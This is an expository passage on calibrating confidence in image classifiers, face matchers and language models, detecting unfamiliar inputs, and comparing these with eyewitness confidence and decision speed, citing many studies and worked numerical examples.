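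Better calibration isn't always worth a loss of accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate network with a better calibrated one from the same family. They assumed a user who could set aside low-confidence answers for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network gave a lower total penalty, even when the user set aside up to 70% of the answers.

Some later networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three designs on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, so its average confidence was probably around 77%. A Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a calibration error of only 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

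On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found with everyday photographs. A hospital therefore can't use a network's design or its ImageNet results to judge how far to trust its confidence on X-rays.

Vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that their raw similarities produce nearly uniform probabilities, with far too little confidence. This happens because the similarities differ so little. If a photograph's similarity is 0.30 to "cat", 0.22 to "dog" and 0.20 to "chicken", softmax gives "cat" 35%. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.05 first gives 75%, and a temperature of 0.01 gives 99.96%. The similarities are the same in all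 three cases, so the confidence doesn't indicate how likely the model is to be right until someone has checked the temperature against known answers.

### When the pictures change

Guo and colleagues chose and tested their temperatures on pictures of the same kind. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, chose temperatures on clean pictures and then tested them on pictures distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows calibration errors for a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. A quarter of the distorted test sets had errors at least as large as the figure in the last column.

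| Method | Median error | Upper-quartile error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but it left large errors under the stronger distortions. In a test on advertising data, it raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113.

Temperature scaling can also harm the calibration of newer, underconfident networks when images are distorted. Distortion usually reduces accuracy more than confidence, which brings an underconfident network's confidence closer to its accuracy. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with 77% confidence, and temperature scaling raises its confidence to 86%. If heavy blur then cuts accuracy to 60% and uncorrected confidence to 62%, the uncorrected confidence is nearly right and the corrected confidence is too high. Hekler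 and colleagues saw this with a network called EVA. At the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling increased its calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034.

More recently, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used satellite images to test 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a set of numbers for a small classifier to use. Some had been trained on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. On two sets of clean color images, both groups had calibration errors of about 0.02. Under moderate simulated cloud, the error rose to 0.25 for the encoders trained on everyday photographs and 0.44 for those trained on satellite or aerial images. Specialized training had made confidence under cloud less trustworthy, which the clean results did not show.

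Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule for setting aside low-confidence answers accepted nearly all answers. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks prevented the decline. One alternative classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off under changes that occur in practice, such as a new scanner, a different patient population or wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks. For a single network, the best remedy was to include a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, when fitting the correction. This improved calibration in the new conditions but often worsened it in the original ones. Networks adapted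 from large general-purpose models were better calibrated in both conditions.

If clear images need *T* = 1.5 and cloudy ones need *T* = 4, any single temperature is wrong for at least one of them. A system could use a different temperature for each, but only if it could tell which kind of image it had received.

### Turning face similarity into a probability

Face matchers don't use softmax, so their scores need a different conversion. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that online face services, including Amazon's, label the score for a pair of faces "confidence". That label makes the need for conversion easy to overlook.

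To convert a score into a probability, engineers collect scores from many pairs of photographs whose identities they know. They estimate how common each score *s* is among pairs showing the same person, *g*(*s*), and among pairs showing different people, *f*(*s*). Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a match as it did for lineups, with *g*(*s*) and *f*(*s*) in place of the identification rates for guilty and innocent suspects. The base rate is now the share of all comparisons that involve the same person. If a score is 99 times as common among same-person pairs, and half of all comparisons involve the same person, the probability of a match is 99%. If only one comparison in 1,000 does, the probability falls to 9%. A company that prints "99%" beside a face has therefore assumed a base rate, which depends on how its customers use the software.

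In *PIC-Score*, Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) assumed equal numbers of both kinds. They tried the conversion with five matchers on four public collections of photographs, fitting it on half of each collection and testing it on the other half, which contained different people. The average calibration error was between 0.06 and 2.9 percentage points, much lower than for most earlier methods they compared.

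The worst errors were much larger. Among results grouped by confidence, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 4 to 55 points. The 55-point gap came from a matcher whose average error on that collection was only 0.9 points. Most pairs in the collection were easy and scored clearly high or clearly low, leaving few in between. Some of the gap may therefore be due to chance, but doubtful pairs are also where an investigator most needs a reliable probability.

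Neto and colleagues also combined several photographs of a person by multiplying their likelihoods, which treats each score as independent evidence. The average error usually fell when they used five reference photographs instead of one. But when a face search finds an innocent suspect, five high scores may all reflect the same resemblance.

A conversion based only on the score can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, tested one on a dataset that labels people as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. It overstated the probability that two Asian faces matched and understated it for Caucasian faces, so Asian people faced more false matches at any threshold.

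Their remedy uses the two faces' templates as well as the score. A small additional model uses the midpoint between the templates, which roughly indicates what kind of faces they are, to adjust the probability. It doesn't need ethnicity labels. Unlike temperature scaling, it can move a true match above a false one that had scored higher. With one matcher, it raised the chance that a same-person pair of Asian faces outranked a different-person pair from 94.2% to 96.0%.

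That is a useful gain, but Brown and Russell warn that the adjustment may not transfer to another population or another way of taking photographs. Their main tests used new pairs of photographs but did not ensure that the people in them were new, so the gain could be smaller for new people.

Poor image quality can cause different errors in face matchers and classifiers. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) describes applying a threshold chosen on good images to degraded ones. In one degraded condition, the matchers accepted fewer than 2% of the searches in which the right person was in the gallery. The few top matches they accepted were all correct. Blur had lowered the similarity scores, whereas softmax can still assign a high probability to the top class for a blurred photograph if that class scores well above the others.

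An agency can test whether a threshold transfers. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) describes a protocol for border control that sets a threshold on one collection of faces and then measures the false match rate on another. The strictest target is 0.001%, or one false match in 100,000 comparisons. Even if it found no false matches, an agency would need about 300,000 independent comparisons to be reasonably sure it had met that target, and as many again for each group it wanted to check separately.

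### Confidence stated in words

Language models start out fairly well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign to the next word match how often that word appears. Developers then train them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This stage, called post-training, makes their calibration considerably worse, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Developers often score the answers with a second model, called a reward model, which tends to reward the language model for sounding confident whether or not its answers are correct.

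Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper found that these numbers were better calibrated than the word probabilities of post-trained models, but still tended to be too high.

The confidence figures that models write are often poorly calibrated for questions about images. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most of the vision-language models tested had calibration errors above 0.25 in the majority of settings, mainly because they were overconfident. Models trained to reason about images did better. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.20 and 0.18 for two sizes of Qwen3-VL on questions about medical images. The errors fell to about 0.10 after researchers adjusted the confidence figures using questions with known answers. These are small models, and the results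 don't provide an error rate for the largest models in use at the end of 2026.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers rewards only the answer, so a model that writes "99%" after everything is not penalized for it. Developers can fix this by adding a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. It penalizes a model by the square of the difference between its stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.27 if it states 95%. The accurate figure gets the lowest penalty, so developers can train for it without knowing the "true" confidence for any question. *ConfTuner* applies this principle.

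Such training can change which errors reach an overseer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the model's remaining errors carried low confidence after training, so a rule for checking low-confidence answers would catch them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, however, that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures a model produces. If a model nearly always writes "95%", it will rarely produce "40%", and training will rarely have a chance to reward that answer.

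Better calibration also doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence reflects how it reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a vision-language model's written reasoning and measured how much its confidence ratings changed. The model's confidence in what it had seen hardly changed in roughly 64–73% of cases before calibration training and 70–79% afterward. The model may have learned how often it is right about questions of a certain kind, which would make its confidence accurate on average but insensitive to a mistake in a particular answer.

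In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made models' stated confidence more accurate without training them. They had models answer practice questions, scored their confidence, and placed a summary of the results before each new question. Across four models, this cut the average calibration error by 58%. Telling witnesses they picked the right person makes them less reliable, but the feedback in this study showed models how overconfident they had been on other questions, which lineup witnesses almost never learn.

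### Good averages and bad conditions

A recognizer can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in a condition that an overseer could easily identify. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence for each of 1,000 photographs. It correctly classifies 95% of the 800 taken in clear weather and 70% of the 200 taken in fog. That is 900 correct answers, so its overall calibration error is zero. If 60% of the next month's photographs are foggy, it will be right only 80% of the time, even though neither the classifier nor its accuracy in fog has changed. Some apparent loss of calibration in new conditions may therefore come from existing miscalibration in a condition that has become more common.

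The 97% accuracy of highly confident witnesses in fair lineups is also an average, and it has the same weakness. People with weak face recognition are much less accurate than their confidence implies, so a detective who knows that a witness is bad with faces shouldn't rely on an average drawn mostly from people who are better at recognizing them.

For both witnesses and machines, the remedy is to measure accuracy separately in each condition. This takes more data than measuring the average. With 100 foggy photographs, the tester could estimate the 70% accuracy only to within about nine percentage points. The tester also has to know which photographs were foggy. If nobody recorded that, the classifier's 90% confidence would pass every check of its overall calibration.

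## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An anomaly detector scores how much an input differs from the training data, so that an overseer can set aside unfamiliar pictures regardless of the recognizer's confidence. Engineers call such pictures out-of-distribution inputs. Some show a familiar object under unfamiliar conditions, and others show something the recognizer never learned. An overseer can allow for a condition such as fog only if someone has recorded which pictures are foggy, but the detector is meant to work without such records.

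### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Many image networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The graph of a ReLU is two straight pieces, so a network of them divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf worked out what follows from this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). Take an image *x*, written as a list of pixel values, and multiply every value by a growing number α. A straight line can't leave one of the regions and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the scaled input eventually stays in one of them for good. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing logit pulls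 further and further ahead, and softmax turns its lead into near-certainty:

largest softmax share at α*x* → 1 as α → ∞

Suppose there are two classes, and the lead of one over the other grows by 0.5 whenever α grows by 1. Confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this rise. A temperature of 2 halves the lead, so the network reaches 99.995% at α = 40 instead.

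The proof makes three assumptions. The network must be piecewise linear, which covers most convolutional networks but not Vision Transformers. No two classes may have logits with identical slopes in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Even when this holds, the result can fail in rare directions where two logits tie for the fastest growth. Finally, the input must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs.

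Still, networks can be highly confident about noise even when its pixel values are within the valid range for real images. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on other small images. They then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. For each network, confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

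Some networks become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example influences the logits less the further away the input is, so the predicted probabilities approach an even split among the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that designers can also protect a ReLU network from overconfidence on distant inputs by adding an extra class constructed to dominate the others there.

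An overseer is more likely to encounter an ordinary photograph of something that isn't on the classifier's list. The classifier can give such photographs high confidence for a different reason, which Li, Lu and colleagues explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier has to learn only the features that separate its listed classes. If it distinguishes cats from dogs by pointed shapes, it might treat an airplane's wings as strong evidence for "cat".

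### What the detectors measure

Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using familiar pictures, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of them. Detectors differ in what they score.

The simplest detection method, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017, flags an input when the classifier's confidence, measured as its largest softmax probability, is too low. This measures how far the top class leads the others. An overseer who already has the confidence figure learns nothing new from this method, and it can't catch a confident false match because it accepts every high-confidence input.

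Energy scores measure the overall level of the logits, so they would differ between the two "cat" photographs in the section on lineups, even though both had the same softmax confidence.

Other detectors look at an earlier stage of the network. Just before it computes the logits, a network reduces each picture to a list of numbers called features. Engineers can run the training pictures through the network, find the average features of each class, and measure how far a new picture lies from each average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

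distance to class *c* = (φ − μ*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ*c*)

Here φ stands for the new picture's features, μ*c* for the average features of class *c*, and Σ for a table of how much each feature varies within classes and how much each pair varies together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's gap from the class average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A gap of 3 adds 9 to the total if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3. The detector flags a picture that is too far from the closest class. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every picture's features so that their squares add up to the same total.

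A nearest-neighbor detector stores the features of individual training pictures instead of averages. It measures the distance from a new picture to, say, the tenth-closest training picture. This works even if a class forms several separate clusters, such as side and front views of cars, whose average may lie in the empty space between them.

Engineers can also show the classifier unfamiliar pictures during training, a method called outlier exposure. For these pictures, they penalize it unless it spreads its confidence evenly over the classes, such as 10% for each of ten classes. Low confidence should then be a better sign that a picture is unfamiliar.

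Outlier exposure works best for inputs that resemble the outliers used in training. Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise as the outliers for a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. The network's average confidence on new noise images fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value. On pictures of house numbers, it fell from 80% to 33%. But on photographs from a collection with 100 other classes, it hardly changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%.

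Li and colleagues found the same limitation when they gave a classifier an "other" class. They trained it on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It could then recognize bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to too many inputs.

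Engineers can run into this problem without retraining the classifier if they tune a detector on a collection of unfamiliar pictures. In *Dataset identity, not novelty* (2026), Lee and Kang fitted detectors to such collections, then tested them on new pictures from the same collection and on a collection not used for fitting. The table shows the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one.

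| Familiar pictures | No fitting | Fitted, same collection | Fitted, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fitting made the detector look much better but perform worse on new collections, because it had learned to recognize the collection used for fitting rather than unfamiliar images in general. The common practice of tuning a single number on a separate validation collection did not cause this problem.

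### How many unfamiliar inputs get through

The standard benchmark, OpenOOD, divides unfamiliar pictures into two groups, "near" and "far". *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near pictures as closer to the known classes in meaning or appearance, and far pictures as more different. When the known classes are ImageNet's 1,000, the far group includes textures and plants, while the near group consists of objects and animals that could easily have been among those classes.

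Shin and Kim report results for many detectors in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026). The table converts some of these results into the number of unfamiliar pictures, out of 1,000, that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
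|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 657 | 515 | 819 | 517 |
| Energy | 686 | 384 | 932 | 854 |
| Mahalanobis | 854 | 630 | 661 | 299 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 691 | 204 | 656 | 249 |
| Nearest neighbors | 742 | 343 | 707 | 323 |

A detector that accepted 95% of inputs at random would let through about 950 of 1,000 pictures. Energy scores are barely better than that for near pictures on the transformer, although they beat maximum softmax for far pictures on ResNet-50. Mahalanobis++ stops roughly three quarters or more of the far pictures on both networks. None of the five methods stops as many as 350 of the 1,000 near pictures on either network.

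When unlisted objects are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pictures show objects that resemble the listed categories but don't belong to them. A detector using maximum softmax on ResNet-50 flags about 34 of those 100 pictures, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only about one in sixteen of the 529 alarms involves an unlisted object, and the detector misses the other 66 unlisted objects.

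An unfamiliar picture can pass the detector even when the classifier is only modestly confident about it, because the threshold has to accept 95% of familiar pictures, including many that the classifier is unsure about. The numbers in the table therefore show how much an overseer can rely on the detector alone, not how many false matches were confident.

Shin and Kim explain the gap between far and near pictures by the features they activate. A far picture tends to activate few of the features typical of the class that the network assigns to it, while a near picture activates them about as much as a real member of the class does, so general measures of strangeness miss it. To catch near pictures, they pick out the 16 directions in feature space that are most active for each class and check whether a picture's values in those directions are normal for the predicted class. Adding this check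 improved the area under the curve for near pictures in all 126 combinations of detector and network they tried. But the gain can be small in practice. With maximum softmax on ResNet-50, the number of near pictures that passed fell only from 657 to 634.

Better networks help, but how much depends on the test. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues tried 21 detectors with a strong recent classifier, EVA02-L, and reported the best detector for each collection of unfamiliar pictures. Only 12 in 1,000 plant pictures passed as familiar, compared with 169 in 1,000 from NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near collections.

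They also built a much harder collection from mistakes in ImageNet. Other researchers had rechecked its 50,000 validation images and found 2,597 that they couldn't assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the list, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that the original labelers had marked as an electric ray. More than half showed close relatives of the class on their original label, such as another breed of the same animal. The best detector for EVA02-L failed to flag 65% of the images in this collection.

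The 650 isn't typical of everyday use, because every picture in the collection had already fooled a person. But the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, which an overseer can't do, so all these figures are optimistic in that respect.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Which detector worked best depended heavily on the training method. Several performed at or near their best on the standard version, on which researchers had probably developed them. Among networks at least as accurate as the standard version, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, so an upgrade that reduces ordinary errors can make unfamiliar inputs harder to catch.

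The same three researchers report in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) that detectors that do well on everyday photographs often do much worse on medical and industrial images. One reason is that the stage of the network with the most useful features varies with the kind of image. Early stages, which respond to simple visual patterns, worked best for some medical images, while late stages worked best for ImageNet. A hospital or factory therefore needs to test a detector on the kind of images it uses.

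### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues think these detectors measure the wrong things, which is a more basic problem than weak performance. An overseer wants to know whether an input comes from outside the training data, but detectors based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and detectors based on features measure whether the input's features are unusual.

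A classifier can be unsure about a familiar picture. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several ImageNet classes, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with pictures of objects outside those classes, logit-based detectors rated the picture from outside the classes as more unusual only about 60% of the time. An unfamiliar picture can also have features like those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector's area under the curve was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

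They argue that no better formula can fix this, because the information isn't in the features. To test this on larger networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which gave it answers that a real detector never has. Even this classifier couldn't perfectly separate the hardest collection from the familiar pictures. Its error was still more than 5% with features from the largest network they tried, which had learned from internet-scale data.

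But 5% is a small part of current detectors' errors, so there is room for improvement. Rozumnyi and colleagues' work on vision-language models supports this. These models compare a picture with written labels, so engineers can add the names of things that aren't on the list and flag any picture that fits those names better. With one such model, SigLIP2, the best detector that used only the listed names missed 718 of 1,000 pictures from the hard collection. Adding a language model's suggestions for close relatives of each listed class reduced the misses to 513, while adding the correct names of the objects in the collection reduced them to only 60. The model's features already contained most of the necessary information, and the difficulty was knowing which names to add.

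Li and colleagues are right that detectors rely on a substitute for the real question, and that the substitute isn't guaranteed to work. But an overseer who mostly expects pictures very unlike the training data can still gain a lot from a detector that stops 80% of them, provided someone has tested it on similar pictures.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably separate wrong answers from right ones. If a picture shows something that isn't on the classifier's list of labels, every label is wrong. But the classifier may mistake an ordinary cat for a dog, which the detector would miss, or correctly label a cat photographed with an unfamiliar camera, which the detector would flag.

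In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger and colleagues objected that research on catching a classifier's failures largely ignored some causes of those failures. They argued that it was unrealistic to test only with new classes and assume that changes in conditions would cause no errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies showing that methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at catching wrong answers.

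Krumpl and colleagues measured both abilities. The table gives areas under the curve for three detectors. GRAM compares how features vary together at many stages of the network with how they vary together in the training data.

| Detector | Right from wrong answers, familiar pictures only | Correctly labeled familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones | Mislabeled familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones |
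|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM is good at detecting unfamiliar pictures, but its score gives no information about whether the answer to a familiar one is right. Maximum softmax is the best of the three at finding wrong answers, but it often confuses hard familiar pictures with unfamiliar ones. That confusion may not matter to an overseer who only wants to know whether to act, since both kinds of picture are reasons to be careful.

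Krumpl and colleagues see these results as favorable to the detectors. Earlier researchers had suggested that detectors might just be picking up misclassified pictures, and GRAM clearly does something else. That is a fair defense of GRAM as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it also confirms that an overseer can't use GRAM to catch errors in general.

The obvious solution is to use two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for the chance of a wrong answer, and accept an input only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), counting every accepted unfamiliar picture as an error. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. On ImageNet with far pictures mixed in, adding a Mahalanobis score to maximum softmax reduced the area from 0.098 to 0.077, about a fifth. With near pictures, it reduced the area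 from 0.241 to 0.226, only 6%. These gains are optimistic because the researchers used the test pictures themselves to choose the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage.

### Why a detector misses lookalikes

An ordinary, sharp photograph of the wrong person closely resembles a face matcher's training data. Engineers train the matcher on photographs of many people so that it can compare people who weren't in that data. A new face is therefore a normal input for it, whereas a new kind of object is unusual for a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories.

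A probe image can be called "unknown" either because the gallery holds no image of the person or because the probe is unlike anything in the training data. An anomaly detector addresses only the second case. When police search for a man who isn't in the gallery, his picture may be clear and typical of the training data, and so may the booking photograph of the lookalike whom the software ranks first. The detector would then have no basis for flagging either picture.

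Checking whether the pair of photographs is unusual doesn't help either. A high similarity score is unusual for two different people but normal for two photographs of the same person, and nobody knows which kind of pair this is. A nearest-neighbor detector that used the gallery instead of the training data would repeat the face search, because it would measure the distance from the probe to the closest stored face. The lookalike is in the results because that distance is small.

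Deciding whether *anyone* in the gallery is the right person is a form of open-set recognition, in which a system must recognize known people or classes and reject inputs that match none of them. Face recognition systems make this decision using the similarity threshold, which is less reliable when the gallery is large.

The fish in Rozumnyi and colleagues' collection is the closest object-recognition example to a human lookalike, but it is an easier problem. A Denison barb and an electric ray are different kinds of animal, so adding one name to the list of labels can separate them. Two men who look alike belong to the same category, so a description of what men look like won't reveal that the software has confused them.

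### What a detector can catch

Detectors are most useful when something about the picture itself has gone wrong or changed. Krumpl and colleagues give examples from medicine and industry: images from a different scanner, an instrument missing from the training images, or foreign material that a sorting machine might classify as food. Someone looking at the picture would often notice the problem at once, but these systems may process far more pictures than anyone can look at.

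A detector can be far better at rejecting obviously unfamiliar inputs than subtly unfamiliar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a vision-language detector with ten classes of small photographs as the familiar inputs. When the detector accepted 95% of those, it also accepted 0.00% of handwritten digits and 37% of photographs from a collection with 100 other classes. A detector like this could reliably detect that someone has connected the wrong data source but miss many individual objects that don't belong.

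Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar object under new conditions. Li and colleagues often prefer a recognizer that handles noisy images or images from another hospital, since the correct label hasn't changed. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) replies that some changes take an input outside the range where the recognizer is reliable, and that the system should then flag the input and discard the prediction.

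Each view makes sense for some changes. Flagging every rainy picture mostly wastes a reviewer's time if tests show that a classifier is still 95% accurate in light rain. But if nobody has tested it in snow, a flag at least lets the overseer know that the classifier's confidence means little there. The system could also use a detector to decide when to apply a different temperature, if engineers had already measured the right correction for that condition.

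Many blurred probe images already score below a strict face-matching threshold, so a detector for unusual inputs is less useful for them than for unusual images that can still score high.

How many errors a detector catches depends on their cause, as the transport police example from the first section shows. Of the 400 high-scoring matches, 20 were false, all among the 40 from the staircase camera. Suppose a detector flags all 40 of those pictures as unusual, along with 5% of the other 360. Officers would recheck 58 matches, including all 20 false ones. Now suppose the 20 errors had instead come from lookalikes in clear pictures taken at eye level. The detector would flag about 20 of the 400 matches, but on average it would catch only one false match and miss the other 19, because their pictures would look ordinary.

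## Signals other than confidence that point to an error

An anomaly detector examines only the input, but an overseer can also look at how the answer was reached, such as how long the witness took to choose or whether a second network gives the same label. To catch a confident false match, the signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones among answers that are already confident.

Many tests of error signals don't measure whether a signal catches high-confidence errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 pictures, 80 with low confidence and 20 with high confidence. A signal that flags all of the 80 and none of the 20 catches 80% of the errors, but it doesn't help an overseer who already distrusts low-confidence answers.

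### How quickly a witness decides

Accurate witnesses tend to choose faster. One explanation is that evidence for each face builds up as the witness looks at the lineup, and the witness picks the first face to reach a threshold. A strong memory of the culprit makes evidence for the culprit's face build quickly, so the witness chooses sooner. If the memory is weak, that evidence builds more slowly, and several faces have a similar chance of reaching the threshold first.

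In a 2009 experiment by Sauerland and Sporer, a stranger asked people for directions, and soon afterward they tried to pick him from a lineup. Those who chose someone within six seconds were right 72% of the time, compared with 36% for those who took longer. Over 96% of the choices made both quickly and with high confidence were right.

Grabman, Dobolyi, Berelovich and Dodson (2019) examined what decision speed adds to confidence as a sign of accuracy. They showed participants a series of faces and tested them with lineups either five minutes or a day later. Dodson's *Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Eyewitnesses* gives the approximate accuracy of the most confident choices, counting fillers as errors. The last column of the table converts these figures to suspect-identification accuracy, assuming a fair six-person lineup, equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, and that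 all errors come from lineups without the culprit.

| Time taken by the most confident participants | Right choices | Right when they pick a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 95% | 99% |
| About 10 seconds | 75% | 95% |
| Longer | Approaching 50% | Approaching 86% |

A slow identification is a strong warning that the witness may be wrong, but a weaker warning that an identified suspect may be innocent, because most of the extra errors are identifications of fillers. Even so, the share of identified suspects who are innocent rises from about 1 in 115 when witnesses are fast to about 1 in 7 when they are slow.

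A rule based on speed would still miss some confident errors. In an invented example of 1,000 completely certain choices, 600 took a few seconds, 300 took about ten and 100 took longer. At the accuracies above, 155 of these choices would be wrong. If police distrusted every choice that took longer than a few seconds, they would catch 125 of the errors and miss 30, about a fifth. They would also set aside 275 correct choices.

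Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence and Response Time as Indicators of Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, studied how quickly witnesses chose from lineups, both in the laboratory and in police records. In the laboratory study, 890 participants watched a video of a man spraying graffiti, played Tetris for five minutes and then saw a simultaneous lineup. Among the 156 highly confident choices the researchers compared, slower ones were significantly more likely to be wrong. That comparison counted every choice from a lineup without the culprit as an error. The researchers also estimated how many of those errors would have been identifications of an innocent suspect, and found too few to show a significant difference.

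The police study used 141 simultaneous lineups from Houston for which officers had recorded decision times. Confident witnesses who took more than 15 seconds picked fillers significantly more often than those who took less than 5 seconds. This evidence is useful because it comes from real crimes, but the comparison includes nine errors at most, since confident witnesses picked only nine fillers in the full set of 187 simultaneous lineups.

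If police can record only confidence or response time, confidence is the better choice. In *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 36 short tests, either lineups or single faces, and measured how often identified suspects were guilty.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy range across confidence levels | Accuracy range across decision speeds |
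|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 64–96% | 78–91% |
| 2 | 93 | 66–93% | 74–86% |
| 3 | 175 | 69–93% | 76–79% |

In the first two experiments, speed helped predict accuracy even among highly confident identifications, and the fast, confident ones were the most accurate. In the third, where participants had studied clear, blurry or grainy photographs, speed hardly predicted accuracy. In most of the experiments, speed was also nearly useless for judging whether rejections were correct.

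Nobody has found a cutoff for decision time that reliably separates right from wrong choices in every setting. Dunning and Perretta proposed in 2002 that accurate witnesses choose within 10 to 12 seconds, but Seale-Carlisle and colleagues found no support for any such cutoff. In an earlier experiment that Carlson and colleagues describe, the best cutoff was 13 seconds when the test came immediately and 36 seconds after a 15-minute delay. Witnesses also took longer with larger lineups. A detective can reasonably trust a choice made in 4 seconds more than one made in 40, but shouldn't accept a choice because it took 9 seconds or reject one because it took 13.

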